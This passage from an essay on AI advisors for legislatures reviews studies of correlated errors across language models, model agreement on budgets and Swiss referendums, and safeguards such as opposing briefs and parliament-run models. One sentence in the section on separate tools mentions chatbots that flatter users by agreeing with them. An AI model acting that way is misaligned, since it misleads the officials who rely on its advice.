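*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a legislature that chooses several of the most accurate models may get advisors that tend to make the same mistakes.

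Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. The panel did no better than its best member.

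Legal questions produced a similar result. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84%, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. Voting therefore helps an office only if it can't tell which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but identifying the correct answer would still have taken someone who could look up the law. A few of the shared errors came from faulty questions or missing documents.

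Switching to a different company's model may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families had only a small and inconsistent effect on how often both accepted a false claim. In one of their tests, which read the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With the correlations from that test, this would rise to 9.8%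 for models from the same family and 8.2% for models from different families. Keeping the same family but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would bring it down to 6.8%, a bigger improvement than switching families.

Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

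### Do models agree about policy?

Most policy questions have no established correct answer, so researchers can measure only whether models agree. That agreement can mislead. The 2025 tariff formula was crude, yet Fortune (2025), citing The Verge, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all offered versions of it. An official who checked one chatbot against the other three would have found that they agreed.

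Different models can also propose similar budgets that depart from what governments actually spend. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Pensions and older people receive roughly 40–45% of such spending in Europe. The four models gave them an average of 15% in Spain and 14% in Germany, and gave housing about four times its real share. Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, were the most similar pair.

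This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prompt didn't ask the models to reproduce current budgets, and it mentioned housing shortages in both countries, though it also mentioned ageing populations. If a legislator took these allocations as a starting point, cutting pensions by more than half would look like the consensus of four independent advisors.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that AI models largely agreed on a Swiss political questionnaire, but some diverged when voting on referendums. On the questionnaire, which Swiss candidates fill in before elections, 19 leading models scored 92.3 out of 100 for agreement with one another, compared with 88.6 for politicians from the same party. Barmettler then asked models to vote on 48 real referendums based on short official summaries. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result 98% of the time and Grok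 4.20 only 60%. Grok voted yes three times, and opposed progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate.

Some models may have remembered the results of the older referendums, so matching the public doesn't prove good judgement. The disagreement between models is more useful to a legislature. An aide who put a proposal to both GPT and Grok would often have got opposite answers, and so a reason to look further. Based on the questionnaire alone, consulting a second model would have seemed pointless.

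Models may also converge when users ask for ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, asked for a metaphor about time, mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of other images, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics. They also note that the original study had no human answers for comparison. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. An aide who wants more options for rail safety could therefore ask one model for unusual ideas before paying for a second.

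### Several vendors, or several answers?

Congress has already approved several vendors, but that doesn't make anyone consult more than one. Having several mainly helps the chamber as a whole, because different members can use different models. In the earlier example, 40 members all used one tilted model, and industry won 2,400 of 4,000 votes. If the members instead split evenly among four models that sided with industry on 60%, 50%, 50% and 40% of the amendments, industry would win 2,000. The tilts would cancel out, although no member's advice would be any better. This wouldn't work if all four models leaned the same way, as the budget experiment suggests they sometimes do.

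An aide can improve a single memo by putting the same question to several models. The aide should examine where the answers differ rather than adopt the majority answer, because the minority answer may be right. Comparing models is most promising on bills that affect AI companies. Models from OpenAI and Google may share many errors about railways, but the two companies have no shared interest in favouring OpenAI. A chamber could require staff to consult models from two different makers whenever a bill would affect one of those makers. Both models might still favour the AI industry as a whole, so the aide would also need a source outside it.

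### Separate tools and opposing briefs

Giving majority and minority committee staff separate tools comes closest to the rivalry that Milgrom and Roberts described. The parties want different outcomes, and each can attack the other's evidence in public. Even a chatbot that flatters its users by agreeing with them does less damage here, because each side will try to refute the arguments it gives the other. The two tools could run on the same model, provided neither side can change the other's instructions or read its chats. But if neither party disputes a clause, neither staff will ask its tool to look for flaws in it.

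A rule requiring opposing briefs could cover more bills. Switzerland has long done something similar for referendums, sending voters an official booklet with a summary, background, arguments for and against, and the government's recommendation. AI makes such briefs easy to produce for routine bills, since all six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested produced arguments for whichever side the user requested.

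Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning suggests that the same aide shouldn't write both briefs. An aide whose boss sponsors the rail-safety bill has little reason to search hard for evidence against it, with or without a chatbot. An opponent's office should prepare the second brief, or nonpartisan staff if the bill has no opponent. Each brief should also propose an alternative to the bill, because two excellent briefs about inspectors could both fail to mention the sensors.

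### What makes a model public?

A parliament or government can also run its own advisor. The Italian and Brazilian chambers have their own systems, and several European governments have built tools for officials. How independent such a tool is depends on who trained the underlying model.

Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Llama, a model that Meta trained and released for others to use. Britain's Redbox, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, also relied on companies' models. AlgorithmWatch also lists two German government tools, F13 in Baden-Württemberg and LLMoin in Hamburg. These tools offer better data security or features suited to government work, such as turning an answer into a cabinet note. But putting a government's name on a company's model doesn't remove the assumptions the model learned in training. A memo from GovGPT and one from Meta's own chatbot might look like two separate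 opinions but share many errors.

Running a downloadable model still gives a public body more control than renting access does. If the body keeps its own copy, the supplier can't change the model's answers overnight, and auditors can examine the model's weights as well as question it. The body can also choose which documents the model searches. A parliament could add committee records and unpublished research from its own library, which would distinguish the model's advice from a commercial chatbot's more than new instructions would.

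Training a model from scratch would give a parliament the most control, but it would cost far more and might produce a weaker advisor. Gorbett and colleagues' formula implies that a second model that makes many more mistakes could increase shared errors, even if its mistakes were less correlated with the first model's. A sensible compromise would be to run an existing open model, test it against commercial ones, and replace it when a better one appears.

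### Costs and new risks

Asking several models costs little money. Chen's reported experiments, which included all 67 models, cost about $270. Staff time is the larger constraint. An aide with ten minutes can read one memo properly or skim three, and the theory of competing advisers assumes a reader who can absorb everything. Offices could save the extra models for important clauses, unfamiliar subjects and bills where a model's maker has a stake.

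Consulting more models also makes it easier for a member to find one that agrees with them. If three independent models each had an even chance of supporting a member's position, at least one would support it 87.5% of the time. The member could quote that one and ignore the others. Greater differences between models make comparing them more useful, but also make this selective quoting easier. A simple defence is to choose the models before asking the question and keep all the answers on file.

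Requiring opposing briefs can create false balance. If 19 good studies find that better brakes save lives and one doesn't, two briefs of equal length make the evidence look evenly divided. A chatbot makes this worse because it can write a polished case for the weak side. The rule should also require the advisors to state jointly how much evidence supports each side. If they can't agree, the legislator at least learns what to ask the witnesses.

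A public model is also open to influence from whoever governs. A minister could change the instructions of a government chatbot more easily than those of ChatGPT, so a parliament that used the government's tool would be taking advice from the executive it is supposed to oversee. This matters in Switzerland, where a committee of the lower house wants an AI assistant for parliament, according to a 2025 news report cited by AlgorithmWatch.

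A parliament's own model would avoid dependence on ministers, but the majority party could still control it. To limit that control, parliament could publish the model's instructions and list of sources, require the opposition's consent to change them, and let members keep using outside models. Access to outside models matters most, because a majority that can change the model can usually also change the consent rule.
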